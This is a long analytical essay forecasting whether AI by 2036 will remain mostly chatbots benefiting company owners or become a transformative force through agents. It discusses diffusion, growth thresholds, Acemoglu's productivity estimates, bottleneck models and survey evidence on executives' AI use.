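# Will AI Be a Tool for Wealthy Company Leaders or a Transformative Force by 2036? The Case for Slow Diffusion Beyond Chatbots

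## Two pictures of AI in 2036 and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming and answering questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the most familiar form of AI has been the chat window, where a person types a question, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. Forecasters disagree about whether most people will still encounter AI this way in 2036, and about who will have gained most from it by then. People often treat these two disagreements as one.

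In the chatbot forecast, people in 2036 use AI much as they did in the mid-2020s, but it gives better answers. A bookkeeper asks a chatbot how to treat an odd invoice, reads the reply, decides whether to trust it and makes the entry herself. The time saved mostly becomes profit for her firm's owners, and the chatbot company's owners gain even more. The futurist John M. Smart comes close to this view in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research project on technology and society. He expects incremental improvement over ten years, with AI remaining "mostly top down" and benefiting powerful actors and holders of capital. His reasons include that personal AI for ordinary people is unprofitable, that AI systems cannot yet pursue goals on their own, and that people deeply mistrust them.

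In the agent forecast, the owner of the same firm types "close the books for March". A system reads the invoices, writes to the suppliers who forgot to send theirs, makes the entries and files the tax return. Similar systems do much of the work in law, research, logistics and many other fields.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes versions of both futures in some detail, though for 2030. In its "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does from 2029 onwards, firms adopt it quickly, and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. In "Slow Burn", people use AI widely, but organisations limit what it may access and decide, and economic growth barely increases. The office suggests that in that scenario AI's economic legacy could still be as modest in 2040 as that of information technology in the 1990s. It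 assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. Even in "Slow Burn", many office workers spend the day managing several autonomous systems, so a 2036 with little beyond chatbots would be a slower future than the slowest one the office described for 2030.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot is an AI product that answers a person's messages one at a time and leaves any action to the person. An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, then plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little supervision. Its tools are other software it can operate, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Associated Press, 2026) uses email as an example. A chatbot helps someone word a reply to a colleague, while an agent could in principle receive the colleague's message, work out what its user would want to say, and send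 the answer.

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies stress different things: OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, Anthropic that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. For sorting real products, the most useful criteria are those of Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents. A product had to meet four conditions to get in:

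- It makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user.
- It breaks a high-level goal into parts, which in practice meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- It can change things outside the conversation, so it needs permission to write as well as to read.
- It copes with under-specified instructions and with new tasks.

*ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, uses a cruder test, separating chatbots from agents partly on the ground that chatbots use no tools. This no longer works well because chat products routinely search the web, and a chatbot that looks something up before replying still leaves it to the person to act.

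The hard case to classify is a system that looks exactly like a chatbot but, given one sentence, works for a day and books a trip, pays for it and files the expense claim on its own. It is clearly an agent by the Index's criteria, since it makes decisions, plans, changes things in the world and fills in whatever the sentence left out.

Products close to this are already on sale or free. In November 2026 Google opened a mode called Tasks to hundreds of millions of users of Gemini, its assistant. Technopolis News' *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model* (2026) explains that Gemini's Chat mode only gives information, while Tasks can phone businesses, book appointments and complete purchases. Users can switch between the two. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes a request about an overdue minivan service. Gemini phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold,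 found a free Friday morning and put the appointment in the calendar, all in under five minutes. This is Google's own promotional example, so it doesn't show how often such errands go wrong. NDTV Profit's *Meet Tab* describes a start-up's assistant that people use by text message rather than through a window of its own. It has, in a founder's words, "its own phone number, computer, and wallet".

So the boundary runs within products and depends on who takes the step with consequences. Staufer and colleagues treat the shared window itself as a hazard, because users may not anticipate which request will set off real actions. The shared window will also make the forecasts harder to score in 2036, because even if everybody is still typing into chat windows, the chatbot forecast could be right or completely wrong. One of Smart's premises no longer holds, since AI systems can now pursue goals on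 a person's behalf, but that does not refute his expectation about who profits.

Agents also differ in how much they can do without the user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, and it follows one request through all five levels while holding the model's ability constant. According to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, Gemini pauses to ask permission before a purchase, which makes the user an approver. Google could remove that pause without improving the model, and a company or a legislature could keep very capable agents waiting for approval for years.

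Forecasts often describe the AI of the 2030s as "intuitive", which can mean that a system infers what someone wants from little instruction. This is close to the Index's fourth condition. The request about the minivan named neither the model of car nor the town, and Gemini took both from data Google already held about the user, so some apparent intuition is good record-keeping. Tom's Guide's *From hyper-personal assistants to mind-reading tech* (2025) uses a stronger meaning, in which the assistant of 2035 anticipates needs before anyone states them. The weaker meaning is enough for the agent forecast. A system that needs a page of instructions for every job saves little work, but one that can act on a single sentence might take over the job.

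### From capability to diffusion

Several steps lie between an AI agent doing a job in a demonstration and that agent changing how people work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the clearest account of these steps and is the best-known statement of the case that AI's large effects will take decades. Four terms describe the steps. Capability is what a model can do under test conditions. An application is a product that puts a capability into a form people can use. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use an application. Diffusion is the spread of productive use through an economy, including the changes in work, organisation and law that it requires.

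*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, uses programming to illustrate every step. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write working code, and researchers measure that capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A company then builds a code editor around the model. To find out whether this application helps, researchers need a different kind of study that compares people working with and without it. Adoption, which surveys can count, happens when somebody who has never programmed decides to use the editor to make a simple app, perhaps a rota for a sports club. Diffusion, which only economic statistics would show, would mean that software made to fit one person or one office became ordinary and changed how firms bought programs and hired programmers.

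The chain can stall at any point, so AI's effects could still be limited in 2036 for different reasons. The Government Office for Science mostly assumes that better systems will be more widely used, but it concedes that adoption could stay low despite high capability if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. In "Slow Burn", capability itself falters after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone much more or less inclined to accept their view. Their reasoning is sound, but it makes the view hard to test against news about models, so the test has to be evidence about how AI is used.

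Depth of use is the share of working hours or tasks that people do with AI, while breadth is the share of people who have used it. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but in the guide's words, "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. In early US estimates that Narayanan cites, around 40% of adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Two people could therefore disagree about how fast AI is spreading without either getting a fact wrong, if one cited the share of adults and the other the share of hours.

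### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The strongest agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By February 2026 the best model could complete around half of tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, according to estimates by the evaluation group METR that the Government Office for Science cites. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this figure is rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that the model behind the original ChatGPT could manage tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes abilities that are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Outside software, consumer agents arrived in quick succession in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, which fills in forms and negotiates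 for its users. OpenAI followed with agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and write code, as described in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

AI performance is much more uneven on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Real work also differs from test work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI adds that people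 remain central to the work. Because OpenAI built these agents and has both the incentive and the means to use them well, most other workplaces are probably further behind.

### Two questions and four possible worlds

"Transformative force" and "tool of the few" answer separate questions about AI. The first is how much AI changes the world, which depends on how far agents spread and how much of the work they do. The second is who controls the systems and who keeps the gains. A technology can spread everywhere and enrich hardly anyone, or have modest effects and be cheap for everyone. Combining the answers gives four possible worlds for 2036.

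| | A few people command AI and keep most of the gains | Command and gains spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **AI remains mostly a chat assistant** | People ask chatbots for help and do the work themselves, while owners and executives pocket most of the modest savings. | The same modest help is cheap for everyone, and workers, customers and small firms keep most of its value. |
| **Agents do much of the work in many fields** | Agents take over much paid work, and the profits and the big decisions belong to those who own the systems. | Agents take over much paid work, and most people either direct capable agents of their own or share in the income through wages, prices or public payments. |

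The chatbot forecast, as Smart and others describe it, belongs in the top left corner. The agent forecast fits one row but could fall in either column. Its enthusiasts usually have the right-hand column in mind. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promises that "everyone" will have an exceptionally capable personal agent, the Associated Press reports.

The British scenarios also separate adoption from concentration, scoring each on its own five-point scale. "Transformation Economy" combines high adoption with a concentrated industry whose profits largely go abroad, which from Britain's perspective puts it in the bottom left of the table. In a third scenario, "Open Frontier", the technology advances no further than in "Slow Burn", but many companies and countries compete at the leading edge, prices stay low and adoption is higher. The scenarios match the table only loosely,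 because the Government Office for Science scores who develops AI and who can afford it, which is only part of the question of who profits.

People can also gain from AI without commanding it. If Zuckerberg's promise came true, a cleaner and a banker might each have an AI agent to deal with landlords and insurers, and both would be better off. But both agents would run on Meta's systems, under rules that Meta could change.

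## What would count as transformative, and how much growth partial automation can bring

If agents do much of the work in many fields by 2036, most forecasters will call the result "transformative". The word has at least three meanings in this debate, including one that even electricity doesn't satisfy, and AI could satisfy one meaning while falling far short of another.

### Three definitions and three test cases

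The oldest definition of transformative AI is from Karnofsky (2016), who described it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for a grant-maker deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI, and he put the chance of such AI within 20 years (by 2036) at at least 10%. The definition captures the right idea but is hard to apply. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a "comparable" change would look like.

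Karnofsky saw the problem and offered a more concrete definition. AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, without help and for about what it costs to employ people. It would also count if it could do all the work of the scientists behind another epoch-making technology, or if AI weapons or surveillance drove an equally large change. The first test is about capability, so AI could pass it before any firm had changed how it operates.

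Economists tend to define transformative AI by a growth threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) calls AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, to at least three to five times its historical average and keeps it there. According to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones instead requires a tenfold rise in the level of productivity, roughly what the Industrial Revolution brought.

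Nearly everyone would call electricity transformative, yet it fails the growth test. US income per head has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, the combustion engine, computers and the internet did not change that trend. Without them, though, growth might have collapsed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared (57% on their most cautious assumptions). If AI merely takes over from older inventions as their contribution to growth fades, it could be enormously important without raising the growth rate.

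Past automation does better on the task-share test, which may be too easy to pass. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks of American business over the past century and judge when machines took over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. They passed the halfway mark some fifty years ago, and the growth rate did not change. A task-share definition therefore needs a list of tasks fixed in advance, as Karnofsky's has, and meeting it may not bring a boom.

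A growth test can mislead if applied too early, as it would have with the internet. US productivity grew by more than 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005, and then that growth rate halved (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). An observer in 2004 could reasonably but wrongly have announced a new era of growth.

In 2026 AI systems proved famous theorems while measured productivity barely moved, although Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, read a large upward revision to the US figures in March as a first sign of gains from AI. AI in 2026 therefore clearly fails the growth and historical tests, but it comes closer on task share. Jones and Tonetti define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and they estimate that it accounts for about half of American workers' earnings. The agents of 2026 are still well short of doing all of this work. An AI that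 could do all of it would almost exactly reach Karnofsky's threshold in the United States and fall below it in countries with more manual work.

The growth threshold is probably the best of the three for a question about 2036, because statistical offices will publish growth figures whatever anyone thinks of AI. It sets a very high bar, though. If growth stays at 2%, that will rule out a second Industrial Revolution, but AI could still have been as important as electricity was.

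### What ten years of growth adds up to

Growth rates compound, so small differences between them become large ones, though not always within a decade.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times today's | 35 years | 116 years |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 23 years | 78 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7 years | 24 years |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2.6 years | 9 years |

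An economy that grows at 3% a year instead of 2% is about 10% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. That is a great deal of money, but few people would notice it in their daily lives. Doubling in a decade takes growth of about 7% a year, a pace that the Windows on Theory post compares to Japan's after the Second World War. But Japan was catching up with richer countries by adopting what they had already invented, which the United States cannot do.

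Only the last row reaches Benjamin Jones's tenfold threshold by 2036, which requires growth of about 26% a year starting now. At 10% a year, the same change would take 24 years, which is still much faster than the original Industrial Revolution. A person could therefore expect AI to be transformative but expect to see only the beginning of that change by 2036.

### Acemoglu's estimate and what newer numbers do to it

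Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a set of tasks and multiplies three things: the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of those that are worth automating, and the cost saved on each. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in a small part of the economy raises overall productivity by that part's share of output times the saving. If haircuts are 1% of output and become 20% cheaper to provide, overall productivity rises by 0.2%.

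In an economy that produces $1,000, his inputs imply that language models could help with tasks worth $199, or 19.9% of the total. Only 23% of that, or $46, would be worth automating within ten years. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of that work, or $26, and AI would save 27% of the labour cost, or $7. That is a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to show up in most statistics after rounding.

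These inputs are now out of date. The 27% came from early experiments with call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks, and the 23% came from a study of computer-vision systems, which is a poor guide to the cost of a chatbot. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides newer ones. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks and assigned each person either one of 13 language models or none. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute on work that met a minimum standard, mostly because they finished sooner, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected that trend to the middle of the coming decade, which implied a productivity boost of 175%, and Acemoglu's formula then gave 19.9%.

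Two changes to Acemoglu's method account for much of Merali's result. Merali leaves out the filter for which tasks are worth automating, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wage. He also uses the rise in productivity where Acemoglu uses the saving in cost. These are different quantities, since a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for each task, and no saving can exceed 100%. The table shows the results with Acemoglu's two steps restored.

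| Calculation | Tasks affected | Worth automating | Saving on labour | Labour's share of cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs of 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Merali as published | 19.9% | all | 175% (productivity boost) | 57% | 19.9% |
| Merali's boost entered as time saved | 19.9% | all | 64% | 57% | 7.2% |
| The same with Acemoglu's filter | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

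If firms adopt AI wherever it can help, about 7% seems the fairest reading of Merali's data. If they adopt it as selectively as Acemoglu assumed, the figure is only 1.7%, even with much better models. The second factor, adoption, depends more on firms than on models, and it changes the estimate fourfold.

*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The share of work covered is almost the same, at 18 to 20% of the wage bill, but tasks went 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in Acemoglu's experiments and 9 to 12 times as fast in the conversations with Claude that Anthropic examined. Anthropic first estimated 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, then lowered this to between 0.7 and 1.2 after allowing for failures and for new bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. Over ten years that compounds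 to between 7 and 13%. Anthropic also skips the filter, on the ground that people who use Claude for a task have already decided that it is worth it. That is fair for its users, but they bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and their choices are weak evidence about firms that have yet to start. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs, and its gain by 2035 is only 1.5%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of such estimates by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026).

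None of these numbers is transformative. Even Merali's 20% would add less than two points a year to growth. With these inputs, the formula can't give a gain above 11.3%, which is 19.9% of tasks times a 57% labour share, and it would reach that only if AI did the labour for free. A larger gain would require AI to do a larger share of tasks. Acemoglu doubts that this share will grow much, because so much work is hard for AI in ways that fluent text doesn't help with. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* notes that copywriters are about 0.17% of the American workforce, while nurses, home health aides and other health workers hold 13% of the jobs. Acemoglu's opponents expect AI to move into such work too.

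*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also argues that Acemoglu's paper promises an account of AI's overall economic effects but sets aside the most important channels. Merali concedes much the same about his own calculation, which keeps the economy's list of tasks fixed and ignores any speeding up of research. The objection is right, so Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what AI does for existing office work.

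### The weak-link argument

Hulten's theorem works for small savings. If AI made a large part of the economy's work almost free, the gain would depend on how much the remaining work limited output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models this case. In the model, growth is limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve, however fast everything else improves. Growth can explode only if AI automates everything, including research.

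Suppose a law firm spends ten hours on each house sale, nine on searches and drafting and one talking to the client. If AI does the nine hours' work instantly, the staff can spend all their time with clients and complete ten sales in the time one used to take. If AI does only five of the ten hours' work instantly, they can complete two. In general, if AI does a share s of the work instantly, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), a result computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

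Making AI faster at the tasks it already does cannot raise that ceiling. If AI is ten times as fast as a person on half of the work, output rises to 1.8 times its original level, and infinite speed would lift that only to 2. If AI stays ten times as fast but does nine tenths of the work, output rises to 5.3 times its original level. Benjamin Jones reaches the same conclusion about research and development. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes his finding that covering many tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few. This partly explains why an AI in 2026 can prove a theorem no mathematician could prove and still not transform the economy, since proving theorems is a very small part of the economy's work.

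Merali's experiment offers a small example of a weak link: the person using the model. On analytical tasks, expert graders scored the best models' unaided answers above 6 out of 7, while people working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse. Firms may therefore gain less from better chatbots than the models' own scores suggest, though the result also suggests that some weak links remain only because nobody has yet removed the person from the task.

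The formula assumes that tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the parts of a car, and that people whose work AI takes over move to the remaining work, as the law firm's staff did. Its users often leave both assumptions unstated. The elasticity of substitution measures how much the proportions change when relative prices do, and it is zero when they are fixed. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, a task that becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others gains only about 3% in relative use. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain when nobody moves to the remaining work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the maximum gain when everybody does. Tadepalli derives this maximum for AI research, but the same algebra applies to any set of tasks that depend on one another.

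| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Elasticity 0.3, freed workers stay idle | Fixed proportions, freed workers move: 1/(1−s) | Elasticity 0.3, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 720 times |

The familiar tenfold figure is therefore a convenient middle case. Jones and Tonetti's most quoted results rest on the case in the first column. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country roughly 2% richer, and less than that at an elasticity of 0.3. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. Those numbers seem too low for the long run, because the calculation leaves out displaced office workers moving into the remaining tasks. They may be a decent guide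 to the first few years, since it takes time for an accountant to retrain as an electrician.

Sustained growth, as opposed to a one-off gain, depends on how fast the remaining human share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the history of automation in American business, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would otherwise have been. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model no longer describes anything at that point. It takes decades to get that far because the last weak links disappear slowly.

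Even a small share of tasks that always need people would limit the growth from automation. Jones and Tonetti suggest some candidates, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient or rewiring an old building. If 5% of tasks always need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output to between three and four times its original level. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the 5%.

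### Can the weak links give way?

One criticism of the model is that people can often find a way around a scarce task. A restaurant that can't hire waiters asks customers to order at the counter, and a school short of physics teachers might use recorded lessons. The elasticity of substitution measures how far this can go. If it is 0.75 rather than 0.3, making cognitive work free more than triples output, even if the displaced workers stay idle. At 1, a single infinitely productive task makes output infinite. Jones and Tonetti defend a low value partly by pointing to computers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

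That is good evidence about machines that need a person to direct them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that it applies to AI, which may supply digital workers who can do the bottleneck tasks themselves. He also objects that equipment can make people faster at the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti's model includes the strong assumption that a computer never makes a person better at a task that the person does alone. But an electrician with an AI that reads old wiring from a photograph might finish in half the time. If a tenth of the work is human, halving the time it takes raises the ceiling from tenfold to twentyfold.

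Much of past growth came from new goods, which a fixed list of tasks leaves out. Jones and Tonetti treat a new invention as a better procedure for an old task, so that a tractor with satellite navigation is a new way to till the soil. They also tried a version with new products and say that it gave many of the same predictions. If AI creates cheap new goods that need hardly any human work, people could shift their spending towards them and away from the bottlenecks. Usually the opposite has happened. As manufactured goods got cheaper, people seem to have wanted more health care and education rather than more of these goods, so spending moved towards those services, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

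The most serious objection concerns the value of s, not the formula. The ceiling is ten when s is 90% but a hundred when s is 99%, so the outcome depends on how close s gets to 100%, and how soon. In the simple case, the ceiling is inversely proportional to the human share. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that this share has shrunk by about 1.7% a year in American business and 4% in the computer industry. For the ceiling to rise by 10% a year, the human share would have to shrink by about 9% a year, more than five times the historical rate for American business.

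The Windows on Theory post explores how that could happen. If tasks become rarer in proportion to their length, and the length of task AI can manage doubles every six months, then the share of tasks beyond AI's reach halves every six months. AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97% in two years. The post calls this scenario extremely aggressive and notes that it ignores diffusion and would break with 80 years of slow, steady automation. A milder scenario, in which AI automates 9% of the remaining tasks each year, still leads to transformative growth within one or two decades.

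Some growth theorists have reached similar conclusions. A 2026 model summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario at the time, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

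Regulation could also keep s from approaching one, since a law requiring a person's approval would leave some of the work to humans. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu thought that a need for human oversight would most likely not prevent explosive growth, but they could not rule out that it would.

Nobody knows what the final value of s will be. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that every published estimate of the human share comes from studies of how people spend their time now, and none measures the minimum share the work requires. A doctor may spend half the day talking to patients, but that doesn't tell us how much of the talking patients would pay for if they had a free alternative. Firms will find out by experiment over the next ten years. The weak-link argument explains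 well why brilliant AI need not bring rapid growth, but it is much weaker as a forecast because it depends on the value of s, which the two sides disagree about.

### What to measure in 2036

Ten years will settle some of this. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy that ends in explosive growth and the one that ends in near-stagnation look the same for about 75 years, so an ordinary decade would not show that weak links are permanent. It would count heavily against their faster simulation, though, and more heavily still against growth of 30%. Official statistics will miss some of the benefit, such as free advice that replaces a paid appointment. But a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be very hard to hide from them. These outcomes would be the most informative:

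- US output per head compared with 2026. About 1.2 times is the old trend, 2 times would match post-war Japan, and 10 times would be an industrial revolution in a decade.
- Growth in total factor productivity of 3% or more a year that lasts beyond the boom in building data centres. The internet's good decade is the reason to wait.
- The share of today's human tasks, from a list that somebody fixes now and weights by wages, that people still do. At the historical rate about 84% would remain in 2036, while the simple model needs that figure to fall to about 39% for growth of 10% a year.
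- The share of Americans aged 16 and over who work or look for work, now about 62%, after an allowance for ageing. A steep fall alongside high output would mean that freed workers had not moved to the remaining tasks.
- The gap between the growth of output and the growth of total wages, which Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, proposes as a warning sign. Capital already took 42% of US business income in 2023, up from 33% in 2000.
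- The share of wealth that the richest tenth of households hold, one of the outcomes that Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. It bears on who gains, and it could rise sharply even if every growth figure above stayed on trend.

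## Whether AI will mainly serve wealthy company leaders

Calling AI a tool for wealthy leaders could mean that company heads use it more than other people do, that they decide how others must work with it, or that owners receive most of the money it makes. Any of these can be true without the others. The head of a hospital may never open the scheduling software she bought, even though it rearranges every nurse's week, and the savings may go to patients, the hospital or the software company's shareholders. The evidence of late 2026 is strongest for the claim that leaders decide how others work with AI and weakest for the claim that they use it more. Owners are clearly gaining relative to workers in the United States, but most of that shift began long before modern AI.

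### Do leaders use AI more than their staff?

Company leaders use AI more often than their staff do, though probably not for longer. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders in American organisations used AI frequently (at least a few times a week) in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of staff who don't manage anyone. In 2023 the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%. The gap between leaders and ordinary staff grew from 8 to 25 percentage points, but leaders were about twice as likely to be frequent users in both years.

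Some of this gap comes from the kind of work leaders do. Gallup says they are more often at desks, writing and planning, which suits mainstream AI tools. In organisations that provide such tools, 67% of leaders and 46% of ordinary staff use AI frequently, a smaller ratio than in the workforce as a whole. Leaders are also few, so at the national rates, a company with ten leaders and 90 other staff would have about five frequent AI users among the leaders and at least 23 among the rest.

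Executives' lead in AI use disappears when researchers count hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI* (Zillman, 2026) reports that American executives averaged 1.7 hours and American employees 1.8, and that 28% of the executives never used it. The two surveys are compatible, because a frequent user may spend only minutes a week with AI. The comparison between executives and employees is loose, though, because they did not necessarily work at the same firms.

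Hours spent using AI will also become a worse measure as agents spread, because a manager can spend a few seconds typing one sentence and leave an agent working all day.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the best-known example of a company head with an AI agent built for his own job. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that he was developing a "CEO agent" to fetch answers he would otherwise have to get through layers of staff, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s Zuckerberg developing AI agent to help with his CEO duties*. That report relied on one unnamed person, but by September *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (Uzzi, 2026, with Julio Ottino) described him as already using it. Meta's employees also have agents, including My Claw, which reads their messages and files and talks to colleagues or their agents. Futurism's *Mark Zuckerberg Secretly Training an AI Agent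 to Do CEO Job* questions whether Zuckerberg's agent does much more than a chatbot. Its advantage presumably comes from how much company information it can access.

### Who decides how other people work with AI

*Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, makes the fullest argument that controlling a technology matters more than using it. They dispute the belief that higher productivity eventually raises everyone's pay. For that to happen, they argue, a new machine has to make an additional worker more valuable to the employer, so that firms want to hire. Workers also need enough bargaining power, through unions, votes or rival employers, to turn that value into wages.

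Either condition can fail. A self-checkout till replaces a cashier but raises productivity little, because the customer now does the scanning. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation". The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, made labour in the American South far more valuable. Planters responded by expanding slavery, and the enslaved people who grew the cotton gained nothing because they had no power to bargain. In Britain, real wages rose little in the first decades of factories. They rose faster later in the nineteenth century, when railways and new industries had created new kinds of work and workers had begun to form unions and win the vote.

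Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that people choose the direction of technology, and that those who choose tend to favour what suits them. Powerful people may do this sincerely, because a confident vision of progress can persuade them as well as everyone else. The two economists think that leading companies in AI have put too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers and too little into making them more useful.

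The historical cases show convincingly that productivity gains don't spread by themselves. They are weaker evidence that anyone can steer a technology towards a chosen result. New industries, unions and the vote came to Britain over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to wages. Inventors also often fail to foresee how people will use their inventions. Nor does the argument imply that the gains must go mainly to the rich. According to the same argument, American workers shared widely in the growth of the mid-twentieth century, when electrified factories created many new jobs and unions were strong.

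The people who make decisions about AI at work are mostly not its heaviest users. Zillman describes bosses who give staff bonuses for using AI, track how much they use it and consider it in performance reviews, but use it only lightly themselves. In a survey, US executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by about 0.5%. Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the survey, suspects that the executives are closer to the truth because employees may not know what their bosses are planning. He recalled one executive who listened to staff discussing how AI might make them more efficient and wondered whether to get rid of them.

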